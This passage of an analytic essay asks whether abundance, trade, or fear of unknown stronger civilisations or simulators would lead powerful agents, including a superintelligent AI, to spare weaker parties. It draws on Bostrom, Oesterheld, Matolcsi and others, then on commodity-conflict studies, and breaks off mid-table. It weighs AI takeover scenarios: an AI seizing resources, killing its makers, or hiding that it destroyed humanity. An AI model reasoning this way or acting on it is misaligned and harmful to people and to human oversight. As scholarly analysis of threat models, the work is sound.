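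Agents that don't yet know who will be strong have a better selfish reason to share. Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody is sure who will build advanced AI, or when or where. They compare this to the veil of ignorance, John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules for society without knowing their place in it. Since most actors value each extra unit of wealth less as they get richer, they would benefit from agreeing in advance to redistribute some of the gains.

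Suppose ten parties have equal chances of controlling 1,000 units, and that without an agreement the losers get nothing. The table shows what different agreements would be worth to a party with the bounded utility curve.

| Winner keeps | Each loser gets | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 units | 0.10 |
| 99% | 1.1 units | 0.57 |
| 90% | 11 units | 0.93 |
| 10% (equal shares) | 100 units | 0.99 |

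Insurance is extremely valuable to these parties, but sharing just a tenth of the total gives them about 93% of the possible benefit. They therefore have a strong selfish reason to want a generous guaranteed minimum, but a much weaker one to go from there to equality. A party with linear utility gains nothing from insurance, because its expected share is 100 units under every agreement.

Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument to power. They think most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They therefore favour a wide distribution of power, or at least some rights that nobody can take away.

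The parties don't need equal chances of winning for this to work. With the bounded curve, a front-runner would prefer equal shares to no agreement unless its chance of winning exceeded about 99.1%, though it would probably demand more than a tenth. But once it has won, keeping everything gives it a utility of 0.999 and equal sharing gives it 0.990, so it has no selfish reason to sign an agreement, or to keep one that nobody can enforce. The parties therefore have to bind themselves while the outcome is still uncertain, and they face the same commitment problem that makes peace between rivals fragile.

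Insurance of this kind also covers only those who have something to offer. Suppose an eleventh party with no chance of winning asks to join. With equal sharing, each of the original ten would get about 91 units instead of 100 and receive nothing in return. They would lose very little utility, but selfish parties have no reason to accept any loss. Rawls's imagined people would include the eleventh party because any of them might turn out to be that party. Real parties already know who they are. A government, for example, knows it will never be a deer, so it lacks this reason to share with deer.

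Bostrom and colleagues note that rapid technological change might redistribute wealth and influence so much that even the richest and best-diversified actors lose their position. If an agent on the bounded curve expects to have 1,000 units, giving up ten to support a floor lowers its utility by about 0.00001. If it also has a 5% chance of ending up with nothing, a floor of one unit raises its expected utility by 0.025. This gives the agent a strong selfish reason to protect people in a position it could fall into, as long as the floor would survive the upheaval.

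### From future selves to other people

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues for impartiality without relying on insurance or abundance. He thinks a superintelligent system may become ethical just by working out what its own goals are.

The argument starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal completely. Even the goal of making as many paperclips as possible leaves many questions open, such as whether to count staples, clips too small to hold paper, or paperclips that nobody will ever be able to use. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so a system with a complex goal has to learn what the goal is.

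Petersen argues that a system can learn its goals by using coherence as its standard. It adjusts its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together, as people do when they work out what they really want. This is meant to solve an apparent problem: the system needs some standard to learn from, and that standard would then seem to be its real goal.

Petersen then argues that coherence has to extend over time. He returns to Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, this time in a version by the philosopher Sharon Street. Street's Hortense schedules a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and try to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks this looks more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference. In his view, a coherent agent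 has to make plans that its future selves will go along with.

For software, the line between a future self and someone else may not be sharp. A program can be copied, split or rewritten, and a later system that pursues the same goal may count as its continuation as much as the original does. Petersen argues that this continuity also extends into the past. The system inherits its goal from its designers, who inherited theirs from other people, so it has to consider all their goals when it works out its own. He concludes that making all those goals fit together is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

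The argument is weakest where it moves from future selves to other people. An agent cares about its future self's success because that self will pursue the goal it has now. For the same reason, it should care equally about a copy with that goal, but this gives it no reason to help a stranger with a different one. For example, a thousand copies of a tyrant might treat one another as a single person and still oppress everybody else.

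Considering where an agent's goal came from doesn't help much either. The designers' intentions are good evidence about an unclear goal, but they matter less as the goal becomes clear. People know they have many of their desires because those desires helped their ancestors reproduce, but they still use contraception. An agent that wants to protect its present goal would also resist giving it up after learning where it came from.

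Petersen considers an older objection from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that I later get the benefit of a sacrifice I make for my future self but not of one I make for somebody else. Petersen replies that copying software shows there is no sharp boundary between persons. But even if the boundary between an agent and its copies is blurred, the boundary between the agent and its victims can still be very clear. Petersen also acknowledges the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent.

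Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent systems will automatically be ethical at about 30%. That seems high given these gaps, though his argument combines several claims, and six independent claims that were each 82% likely would have only about a 30% chance of all being true. He also admits that the argument may fail for a system whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly, and it would be no more likely to persuade a ruler who knows exactly what he wants.

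Arvan (2020), in *Derivation of Morality from Prudence*, makes a related argument from an agent's uncertainty about its own future values. The agent may become more selfish, or come to care about all sentient beings. Arvan thinks it is prudent to act on terms that all of the agent's possible future selves could accept. He argues that because some of those selves would care about all sentient beings, terms that are fair to all the selves are also fair to every sentient being.

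Arvan reports that critics have asked why an agent should consider very unlikely future selves at all. If an agent has a 1% chance of coming to care about animals, ordinary prudence gives it a small reason to protect them, not a reason to weigh their interests equally with its own. Arvan gets equal weighting by not letting the agent bet on probabilities, a restriction that an expected-utility maximiser would not accept. The agent might also come to enjoy cruelty, and it isn't clear why it should ignore that possible self. An AI system or ruler that could prevent its values from changing would no longer face uncertainty about what it will care about.

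### Trade in goods that everyone values

Agents that care slightly about the same things can sometimes gain a lot by promoting those things together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill his galaxy with simulations of himself, which only he values, or with flourishing civilisations, which they all value. Everyone has linear utility and values his own simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of flourishing.

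Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each values a galaxy of flourishing civilisations a thousandth as much as a galaxy filled with copies of himself. Acting alone, each fills his galaxy with copies. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of them and is a thousand times better off. This is a form of moral trade, in which parties with different values adjust what they do so that each gets more of what it values. In a simpler case, someone who values freedom and someone who values pleasure each change their galaxy a little to suit the other. That can at most double what each gets, since there are only two galaxies. Trade over goods that everyone values can bring much larger gains, and it works well for agents with linear utility. This matters if MacAskill is right that rich parties will mostly bargain over desires that are hard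 to satisfy.

In another example, Forethought imagines ten billion people and $100 trillion in total wealth. Each person's utility rises with the square root of spending on ordinary comforts, linearly with spending on simulations of themselves, and linearly but very weakly with spending on flourishing. Someone who owned all the wealth would spend $400 on comforts, nearly all the rest on simulations and nothing on flourishing. If the wealth is divided equally, flourishing still gets nothing unless people coordinate, in which case it gets $99 trillion. Coordination requires at least five billion participants, because each person values their own simulations five billion times as much as flourishing.

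These gains are not a strong reason for restraint, though. In the case of the million galaxies, suppose each person values a galaxy of flourishing at 1 point and a galaxy of simulations of himself at 1,000. The agreement gives him a million points, but he would get a billion if he seized all the galaxies and filled them with simulations of himself. If failure is worth nothing, trade raises his break-even probability of success a thousandfold, from 0.0001% to 0.1%, but he should still attack if he has a 1% chance of winning.

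The agreement is also hard to enforce. Everyone would like the others to contribute to flourishing while he goes on making simulations of himself. Forethought finds that a voluntary contract requiring every signature fails if one person refuses, while one requiring only 90% tempts people to leave it to others. Someone might even alter his own mind to stop valuing the shared good, so that nobody would expect him to contribute. Forethought therefore prefers widely distributed power with governments that can tax.

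It also discusses a more speculative solution to free-riding. Some people think that their own choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere in the universe, or in other universes, will choose. If so, even a dictator might fund goods that distant agents value, because his choice would be evidence that they were doing the same for him. This reasoning could matter a great deal to agents who accept it, but it requires an unusual theory of rational choice and a belief that enough other agents decide in the same way.

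Spreading power widely doesn't always increase spending on shared goods. Suppose everyone needs one unit to be fully satisfied and spends the rest on a shared good, even if no one else contributes. A dictator with 10,000 units would spend 9,999 on the shared good. A thousand people with the same total would spend 9,000, because each first spends one unit on themselves. Forethought also considers people who give a fixed fraction of their wealth to such goods however much good it does, so coordination doesn't change how much they spend.

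Even when trade works, it favours what the traders care about, which may not include everyone's interests. Forethought notes that people who valued national benefits a hundred times as much as universal ones would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. A group might also agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to create only minds like its own. Animals and powerless people benefit if enough of the traders care about them, but they have no say in what gets funded.

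### Whether impartial agents lose influence

Hanson argues in *For Long-Term Influence, Pick A Side* that trying to help everyone equally can be self-defeating. Families, firms, nations and religions compete over long periods and depend on loyal members to survive. If impartial people divide their efforts equally among everyone, the groups they belong to will grow more slowly than groups whose members favour their own, and eventually fewer people will be inclined to help everyone.

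Small differences are enough to produce this effect. Suppose two groups start out the same size, and the impartial one grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly because some of its resources go to outsiders. After 1,000 years it will be about 37% of the other's size, and after 10,000 years about one 22,000th. Hanson thinks ordinary morality lasted because it did not require this much. It sometimes called for sacrifices for rivals, but people's associates rewarded moral behavior enough to offset these sacrifices on average.

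This objection is strong against equal weight but has little force against a floor. If supporting the floor slowed a group's growth by a billionth a year, the group would fall behind by 0.1% in a million years. The objection also assumes that faster-growing groups can crowd out slower ones, which they could not do if everyone kept a secure share of the stars. A slow group would still make up a shrinking fraction of the total population until the others ran out of room.

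An impartial agent could also save and invest as much as its rivals and wait until competition ended to use its wealth to benefit everyone, provided its values survived that long. Hanson objects mainly to the most direct way of helping everyone. He accepts that groups can cooperate for mutual benefit as long as each is ready to put itself first if negotiations fail. For example, they could agree to fund a guaranteed minimum through an enforceable tax on all groups, set so that contributing didn't make any group fall behind its rivals.

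## Unknown stronger parties as a reason to treat the weak well

An agent that has beaten every known rival knows of nobody left who could tax it or punish it for cruelty. But it can't be certain that it is the strongest party anywhere. It may meet a stronger one in the distant future, or one may already be watching, and that party may treat the agent as the agent treated the weak. If so, even an agent with a decisive advantage has a selfish reason to leave the weak alone.

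This argument depends on a large and inhabited cosmos, not on abundant resources. An agent that could never own more than one star would have the same reason to be careful. In one respect the argument conflicts with abundance, because the usual estimates of the cosmic endowment assume that nobody else has claimed the stars, and an agent has less to fear from strangers in an emptier universe.

### Civilisations met later

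The simplest version is about reputation. The agent spreads through space and eventually meets another civilisation, which learns how the agent treated those once in its power and treats the agent accordingly.

A stranger of similar strength would have good reason to care how an agent has treated the weak. It has to decide whether to trust the agent to keep a treaty, and an agent that killed its makers as soon as it could may do the same to a partner once the balance of power shifts. A record of sparing the weak when nothing forced it to is better evidence than a promise. But a much stronger stranger doesn't need to trust the agent, because it can take what it wants. Reputation therefore matters less with the overwhelmingly powerful parties that the argument relies on than it does among near equals.

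Some defenders reply that the powerful stranger can't be sure it is the strongest either. They imagine an alliance whose one rule is to be kind to those weaker than yourself so that those stronger than you will be kind in turn. An agent could join by following the rule, without ever meeting another member. Powerful AI systems might prefer an alliance that protected only agents at least as powerful as themselves and left people out, but a still more powerful system could then exclude them in the same way. Critics object that an agent that has never seen a stronger one will probably exploit the weak anyway, just as a lion that has never seen a dragon will probably eat a gazelle even if warned about dragons.

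### The cosmic host

A stronger party might influence the agent without meeting it. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of galaxy-sized civilisations, superintelligent machines, gods, or, if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it. He thinks a host probably exists because it could exist in several ways, for example if space is infinite or there are many universes.

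Bostrom then argues that the host could influence places it doesn't control. If an agent here wants something to happen in the host's territory, the host can predict how the agent will behave and grant the wish only if it expects to like that behaviour. An agent that realises this has a reason to behave as the host would like, even though the two never communicate. Members of the host might predict one another in the same way, or advanced societies might tend to develop similar values, and either could produce shared norms. A new superintelligence would have a prudential reason to follow those norms and would be better than we are at working out what they are. Bostrom also gives moral reasons, such as a guest's reason to follow house rules, but a purely selfish agent would ignore them.

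In Bostrom's account, a good "cosmic citizen" respects the interests of the host, which is the strong party, so this does not by itself protect the weak. People benefit only if the host cares about them, or about how newcomers treat those they have overtaken. Bostrom mentions that the host might care about the welfare of individuals in distant regions, but does not claim that it does.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if people ever build a superintelligence that shares their values and settle much of space, they should run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. If an AI system takes over one of these simulated worlds and permanently commits to leaving people free on Earth, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it harms people, the best it can expect is a server to run on. An AI system that took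 over the real Earth couldn't rule out that it was in one of the simulations, so it would have a reason to spare us.

A system that only wants paperclips loses one planet by sparing people if its world is real and gains ten if its world is one of these simulations. Sparing them is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being in such a simulation is above one in 11, or about 9%. If the simulators gave it 1,000 planets, a chance of 0.1% would be enough.

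### Cooperating with agents one never meets

Another version of the argument requires no meeting or observer. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts it from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people who can't communicate each choose between keeping $5 and giving $2 to every other player. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by keeping than by giving. But each player gets $38 if everyone gives and only $5 if everyone keeps.

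Hofstadter thought that players who know they reason alike should all give, because each can expect the others to reach the same conclusion, an idea he called superrationality. Even if the players aren't identical, giving is the better bet when a player's decision to give raises the probability that each of the others gives by more than about 13 percentage points. But the decision is only evidence of what the others will do, not a cause of it, so an agent that considers only the effects of its choice should keep the $5.

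Oesterheld extends the idea to civilisations that can never contact each other, and argues that it doesn't require anyone to repay a favour. He imagines a long line of people who don't know their places in it. Each can keep $2 or give $5 to the next person, who can't give anything back. A player who gives can expect that the previous person, who reasons the same way, has probably given too. Giving has the higher expected payoff if it raises the chance that the previous person gave by more than 40 percentage points.

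He applies this to a civilisation that discovers a much more primitive one. The stronger civilisation's advisers notice that the other is poorly defended and recommend that their leader destroy it for its resources. Oesterheld thinks the leader has good reasons to refuse if the decisions of different civilisations are closely enough correlated, because a leader who shows mercy can then expect mercy from stronger civilisations.

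This version also comes closest to supporting impartiality. Oesterheld argues that to get all the possible gains, every cooperator should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of all the cooperators' utilities. But he thinks they can safely leave out anyone who doesn't cooperate superrationally, because every cooperator knows that this rule won't exclude her. Few people and no deer reason this way, so the weakest would have to rely on enough cooperators happening to care about them.

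### The insurance sum

Sparing the weak can be seen as a form of insurance. In the earlier example, a machine that surrounds the Sun with collectors would give up 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's energy by leaving the Earth its sunlight, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. An agent with linear utility should accept this loss if doing so lowers its chance of losing everything by more than the same fraction, about one in 2.2 billion.

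Suppose the agent sees a one-in-a-million chance that something stronger will one day judge it, and a 1% chance that such a judge would destroy agents that had killed the weak and leave the others alone. Sparing people then lowers its risk of being destroyed by one in 100 million, which is about 22 times the share of its resources it gives up to spare them. An agent that is easily satisfied has even more reason to spare them. If it has 1,000 units of resources and the bounded utility curve used earlier, it should spare people if doing so lowers its risk by more than about one in 2.2 trillion.

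The insurance argument depends on the agent giving up very little. If a resource-hungry agent could take all the stars, leaving half to a weaker rival would mean giving up half of what it wants. Only a 50-percentage-point reduction in its risk of ruin would justify that. The argument therefore supports sparing the Earth's sunlight far better than it supports equal shares.

The small premium may be an underestimate, because it leaves out the delay needed to keep the Earth habitable. Matolcsi estimates that the machine could lose up to one part in 100 million of the resources within reach by delaying a year, if other civilisations are expanding towards the same galaxies. In the example above, that loss would cancel the whole benefit.

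### What the sum leaves out

The people the machine spares may be dangerous themselves. An earlier example gave them a one-in-a-million chance of eventually overthrowing it, which is 100 times the reduction in risk that mercy brought in the example above. The machine would have to guard them closely for mercy to make it safer overall.

A stronger party may also have the opposite norm. It might destroy agents that leave potential rivals alive, or that waste sunlight. Let *a* be the chance that mercy saves the agent from a stronger party and *b* the chance that mercy brings ruin on it. If *c* is the cost of mercy as a fraction of what the agent owns, and *d* the risk from those it spares, a resource-hungry agent should show mercy if

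$$a - b > c + d$$

With good guards, *c* and *d* together might come to about one part in 700 million. The agent needs *a* to exceed *b* by more than that, but it doesn't need to think a merciful judge is likely. If it has no idea whether *a* or *b* is larger, the formula gives it no reason to treat the weak well. The formula also gives no reason to an agent that ignores very small probabilities, as some philosophers recommend.

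Stronger parties might instead have norms that favour taking resources over restraint. Bostrom lists several ways a cosmic order might weigh its members' wishes, including one vote per person, one vote per unit of energy, and more votes for the more powerful. If power brought more votes, an agent might gain influence by taking everything it could. Bostrom also considers a cosmic host made up mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. If such failures generally produced AIs with the same goal, the host might prefer our AI to share that goal, even if pursuing it used a lot of resources.

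A machine may find it easier to hide that it destroyed humanity than to refrain from doing so. It might erase every trace of humanity, or store people's minds and revive them only if somebody came asking. This wouldn't fool a simulator, who can see everything in the simulation, and it may not fool distant astronomers, because the machine can't recall light that has already left the Earth. Keeping copies of people may also not count as sparing them. Matolcsi would give only two planets, rather than ten, to a machine that killed everyone but kept them running as software.

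Judgement may also come too late to matter. Matolcsi argues that expanding civilisations are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise one of them would have settled the Earth already. If both sides expand at close to the speed of light, they will meet after 50 million years at the earliest. Even an agent certain that it would meet a judge then, and that having shown mercy would save it, would not give up the Earth's sunlight if it discounted the future by more than about one part in 2.3 million a year. This objection affects only the version about later meetings, since a simulator could deliver its verdict within a year.

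Finally, the insurance calculation assumes that a small kindness protects everything the agent owns. A stronger party that treated the agent exactly as the agent had treated the weak would be much less generous than that. For example, a machine that left people a two-billionth of its income would get a two-billionth in return.

Suppose an agent gives the weak some share of its resources. If it later meets a stronger party, it gets the same share of an equally large total; otherwise, it keeps what it didn't give away. The table shows the share each kind of agent would do best to give.

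| Chance of meeting a stronger party | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded, total of 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | nothing | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 1% | nothing | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | nothing | 10% | 25% |
| 50% | any share | 50% | 50% |

An agent with logarithmic utility does best by giving a share equal to its chance of meeting someone stronger, so if that chance is one half, it has a selfish reason to divide everything equally. At lower probabilities, the bounded agent gives more than the logarithmic one because it loses very little by being generous. The resource-hungry agent gives nothing until it thinks it is more likely than not to be the weaker party. It would spare the Earth for a judge who rewards a token kindness with complete safety, but not for one who returns only what the agent gave.

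### An agent that knows it is strong

Superrational cooperation depends on agents resembling one another, so it can fail if the strong know that they are strong. Oesterheld shows this with a version of his line in which people know their positions. The person at the front has nobody above her, so she gains nothing by giving and keeps her $2. The second person foresees this and keeps his money too. The third foresees the second's choice and does the same, and so on down the line, so nobody gives anything.

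Gloor (2017), in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*, explains that two agents who reason the same way can expect to decide alike if they also face similar decisions, including similar payoffs. Irrelevant details, such as the colour of the button they press, can differ. A weak agent gives up nothing today by promising to be merciful if it ever becomes strong, whereas a strong agent that spares its victims gives up their resources. The weak agent's promise is therefore poor evidence about what the strong one will do, and the strong one can't assume that its own choice reflects how the weak would behave in its place.

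A strong agent's safety depends more on how even stronger agents behave. They face much the same choice it does, so their choices may still be correlated with its own. But if it is sure that no one is stronger, it has no one whose mercy it could hope to influence.

Oesterheld's answer is updateless reasoning. An updateless agent chooses the policy that would have been best before it learned its position, and follows that policy even after learning that it is now at a disadvantage. In a line of 1,000 people, a policy of giving earns someone who doesn't know her place $4.995 on average, because 999 of the 1,000 receive $5. A policy of keeping earns her $2. If the person at the front is updateless, she gives away $5 even though it costs her $2, and nobody below her has a reason to stop giving.

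This works if agents are updateless from the start, or bind themselves before they learn how strong they are relative to others. It gives no reason to treat the weak well to someone who already knows that no one is stronger than she is and has never reasoned this way. This is why Matolcsi requires the AI to commit to sparing people before it becomes clever enough to test whether it is in a simulation. Bostrom likewise warns that some prudential reasons for following cosmic norms may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation would no longer have.

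However, the agent may never escape this uncertainty. Oesterheld suggests that civilisations might hide so that none of them can tell which is strongest. Even a slight doubt may be enough to justify mercy when it means giving up very little. In the line of people, someone who reasons exactly like everyone else should give only if there is more than a 40% chance that somebody is above her. The same agent would need only a one-in-2.2-billion chance that something stronger has the agent in its power, and would otherwise take everything, to justify sparing the Earth's sunlight.

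A weaker correlation raises this figure, but it stays small. If the agent's mercy makes a stronger party's mercy only one percentage point more likely, the agent should still spare the Earth if the chance that such a party exists is above one in 22 million. So an agent that knows it is very strong can still have this reason for small mercies. The argument fails if the agent has no positive correlation with any stronger party. It also fails if the agent is practically certain that it is the strongest, unless it is updateless.

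### What would have to be true of other civilisations

The argument can guide action only if other civilisations can affect something the agent wants. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, notes that a paperclip maximiser might value only the paperclips it makes itself. Distant agents could then do nothing for it, however many there were.

He suggests giving an AI system an extra desire that others can easily satisfy. For example, it could want as many distant AI systems as possible to store a particular small file. The system would then have a reason to do what others want in return, and some of them might want it to treat people well.

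Bostrom imagines a paperclip maximiser that has 100 billion galaxies and a fairly weak desire for distant AI systems to store a particular file. He says it would give up a billion galaxies to get 1% of those systems to store the file, although his formula gives only 100 million. Even if the distant systems captured just 1% of the value of those 100 million galaxies, only 1% of the systems cared about people, and those gave people 1% of the weight in their decisions, people would still get 100 galaxies. But the incentive can vanish if advanced civilisations are extremely rare. It also requires someone to design the agent's desires, which nobody can do for a ruler who already has his own.

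Simulators who reward kindness to people will exist only if some civilisation with roughly human values succeeds. Matolcsi reports an objection from the AI researcher Nate Soares, who suspects that our success or failure may already be almost settled. If success required 75 more coin flips to land the right way, its chance would be about one in $4 \times 10^{22}$, and the few survivors could hardly offer enough in exchange for a single star for everyone else. Matolcsi replies that the relevant rate is how often civilisations broadly like ours succeed, including those whose history diverged from ours centuries ago. He adds that simulators could make up for a low success rate by running more simulations. He concedes that an AI system might face too many possible simulators with different goals to know whom to please, though he thinks this unlikely.

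Above all, the argument requires mercy towards the weak to be more common among the strong than cruelty, or at least to bring larger rewards. Nobody has observed another civilisation, so the only direct evidence is how people behave. People have laws against cruelty to animals, but they also keep billions of animals in factory farms. If stronger civilisations treat us as we treat chickens, an agent that spares the weak can't expect much in return.

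## What has happened when resources grew

No society has yet foreseen a thousandfold expansion and then lived through it, so the argument from abundance has had no direct test. Researchers have, however, studied whether people fought more or less during much smaller booms. These cases are most informative when the people who could have started a fight knew the growth was coming and stood to gain from it if peace held.

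### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia's civil war began with a communist insurgency in the 1960s and later drew in right-wing paramilitaries. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) used records of attacks, clashes and deaths in more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Because world prices have little to do with fighting in any one Colombian town, they could compare violence in places that produced a lot of a commodity with violence in places that produced little as its price rose or fell.

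The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. This led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes and 14% more deaths in the average coffee municipality, relative to areas that grew no coffee. The price of oil rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, which led to 14% more paramilitary attacks in the average oil municipality. Violence increased both where people got poorer and where there was more wealth to take.

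Dube and Vargas explain this with two opposing effects. Higher wages reduce violence because people have more to give up by joining an armed group (the opportunity cost effect), while a richer prize increases violence because there is more to steal (the rapacity effect). Suppose a farm worker earns 10 a day and an armed group can pay him 8, so he stays on the farm. If the price of coffee falls and his wage drops to 7, joining the group pays better. It also pays better if his wage stays at 10 but stolen oil money lets the group offer 12.

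Coffee takes a lot of labour to grow, so a higher price has a large effect on wages and, in terms of the break-even formula, raises the value of peace to a possible recruit. Oil takes little labour, so a higher price mostly raises the value of a successful grab. The same pattern held for six other exports. Higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco went with less violence, and higher prices for coal and gold went with more.

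Other evidence supports this explanation. When the price of coffee collapsed, wages and working hours fell more in coffee areas than elsewhere. When oil prices rose, oil municipalities collected more revenue, and kidnappings of politicians and other leaders increased. An earlier draft of *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2009) describes how armed groups gained access to this wealth. Thieves drilled so many holes in the main oil pipeline that people called it "the flute", and the mayors of six oil towns gave one paramilitary group control of over half their budgets.

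Dube and Vargas also checked whether coffee farmers had switched to coca, the plant used to make cocaine, and so attracted drug violence. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in coffee areas. Local governments also don't seem to have simply hired paramilitaries to guard the oil, since paramilitary massacres rose along with the oil price.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. In the 2009 draft, the coffee collapse led to 4% more guerrilla attacks and 7% more paramilitary attacks, each less than a quarter of the published figure.

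### The same question in other countries

In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (2020), Blair, Christensen and Rudkin screened 3,346 search results and combined the findings of 46 studies that, like the Colombian one, compared places over time as world prices changed. Across all commodities, the average effect on conflict was almost exactly zero. When prices rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their typical variation, conflict changed by about a thousandth of its own standard deviation, which is well within the range of chance.

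This average combines effects that cancel out. Higher farm prices reduced conflict, while higher oil and gas prices increased it. Higher prices also increased conflict over minerals that people dig with simple tools, such as gold and diamonds from riverbeds. In that case, ease of theft seems to have mattered more than the extra work, which should have reduced conflict on its own. This kind of mining employs many people, but the stones are small and valuable, anyone can dig for them, and the fields are too large to guard.

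Blair and colleagues inferred how much labour each commodity needed and how easy it was to steal from the type of commodity, without measuring either directly. Some other difference between oil and crops could therefore explain part of the result. However, they cite a study that compares different ways of producing the same crop, bananas. Higher prices made conflict worse only where bananas grew on large plantations, and not where most grew on small farms that used more labour.

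The study in this collection that looked at the start of full civil wars, meaning conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, is an apparent exception, because it found little sign that higher farm prices prevented them. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, traces this to how the study measured prices. The study averaged the prices of a country's exports using weights that changed as the exports changed. But a country heading towards war may export less coffee because of the unrest, which changes the average even if no price has moved. Using fixed weights for 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, Ciccone finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in farm prices cut the risk of a civil war starting by about 30%.

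Ciccone also cites research on oil and conflict in 132 countries between 1962 and 2009. Rising oil prices made conflict worse in countries with a lot of oil on land, but reduced it in countries with a lot of oil offshore. A likely reason is that rebels can attack a pipeline much more easily than a platform at sea, while a government can use the income from either to pay soldiers or buy off opponents. More valuable resources may therefore bring peace if only one side can reach them, but this peace depends on that side's strength and may not benefit anyone else.

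### Which effect fits wealth made by machines

Machines that build other machines would resemble oil more than coffee because they would need few workers. Higher output would therefore do little to raise the wages of people who didn't own the machines. If those people's incomes stayed the same while the owners' wealth grew, abundance would give them a selfish reason to seize some of that wealth rather than show restraint.

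Suppose an outsider has an income of 1 in peacetime, could get 10 by seizing everything, and would be left with nothing if it failed. The table shows how its break-even probability changes when the prize grows a thousandfold, using the linear and bounded utility curves from earlier.

| | Linear | Bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Before the expansion | 10% | 55% |
| Only the prize grows | 0.01% | 50% |
| The prize and the outsider's income both grow | 10% | 99.9% |

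Growth gives the bounded outsider a strong reason for restraint only if the outsider shares in it. Without a share, the bounded outsider has slightly less reason for restraint than before, and a linear outsider will attack at almost any odds. This fits the Colombian evidence well, because coffee money reached the people who might otherwise have fought and most of the oil money did not.

How easily others could seize the machines also matters. A computer program, like a diamond, is easy to carry away, but running a large one may require a building full of chips that its owner can guard. A government could seize that building more easily than a thief could. Distant star systems may be more like offshore oil, if MacAskill is right that they are easier to defend than to conquer. The danger of rapacity would then be greatest early in an expansion, while most of the new wealth was still on or near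 Earth.

Colombia also shows that giving towns a share of the revenue helps the townspeople only if the towns can protect it. A 1991 reform had moved more public money to local governments, many of which were too weak to resist armed groups. This made stealing from public budgets more important to those groups.

None of these cases closely resembles the one Drexler describes. Oil prices in Colombia doubled about one and a quarter times, whereas a thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings. The war was already under way, the gains could vanish when prices fell again, and nobody had offered the fighters a permanent share in return for peace. A poor farm worker choosing between two employers is in a very different position from a ruler deciding whether to attack a rival. The commodity studies are good evidence about who needs to benefit from growth for it to reduce fighting, but weak evidence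 about how much fighting would remain if the growth were enormous and everyone benefited.

### Development, trade and war between states

States resemble Drexler's parties more closely, because they control armies and keep much of what their economies produce. Many writers have hoped that trade and growth would make war between states unprofitable. The journalist Thomas Friedman claimed that no two countries would fight while both belonged to the same global supply chain. After the First World War, the economist John Maynard Keynes warned that deliberately impoverishing Germany would lead it to seek revenge. In *Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict* (2024), Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues cite both men but describe the evidence as mixed. Some studies link better economic opportunities to less conflict, while others find that countries rich in natural resources are involved in more international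 conflicts and are more likely to be attacked.

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that economic development, open financial markets and similar interests between countries explain much of the peace that others had credited to democracy. He thought rich countries had less reason to conquer their neighbours because modern production depends on skills and finance, which an invader can't easily seize. But development also makes it easier to send forces abroad, so rich countries may fight more often over distant disputes. Critics have mainly disputed his claim about democracy. Allan Dafoe, for example, argued in 2011 that the link between democracy and peace returns once the statistical model is set up properly.

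If Gartzke is right about why conquest became unprofitable, automation could make it profitable again. A city's engineers may flee an invader or refuse to work, but automated factories would keep running for whoever controlled them. In that respect, an automated economy would be more like older economies based on farmland and mines than like the modern trading economy.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate in historical comparisons between states, because countries that already expect peace are more willing to trade and invest. Many rich countries have also had allies or nuclear weapons to deter attack, so their restraint may owe more to the danger of fighting than to contentment with what they have. That still fits Drexler's argument, which relies on both danger and contentment, but it makes the effect of wealth alone hard to estimate.

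Sudden changes may matter in addition to the level of wealth. Reddmann (2024), in *Peaceful Alternatives to Asymmetric Conflict*, cites an analysis of past conflicts that found states were more likely to go to war after economic and climatic instability. An expansion that made states richer on average could still be dangerous if it made each state's future harder to predict.

### A chance to produce instead of fight

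Laboratory games can isolate causes that occur together in history. Reddmann and colleagues used a contest between an attacker and a defender who each start a round with 20 units. Each secretly decides how much to spend on the fight, and neither gets back what it spends. If the attacker spends more than the defender, it takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise, each keeps what it didn't spend.

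In one version, 62 pairs could only fight or save. In another, 59 pairs could also invest in production, which returned 30 units if they invested enough. The amount needed varied unpredictably each round, between 9 and 17 units. Each pair played 60 rounds for small sums of money. The table compares their average behaviour with what game theory predicts for players who care only about their own earnings.

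| Average units per round | Fighting only | With production |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' spending on the fight, predicted | 5.0 | 4.9 |
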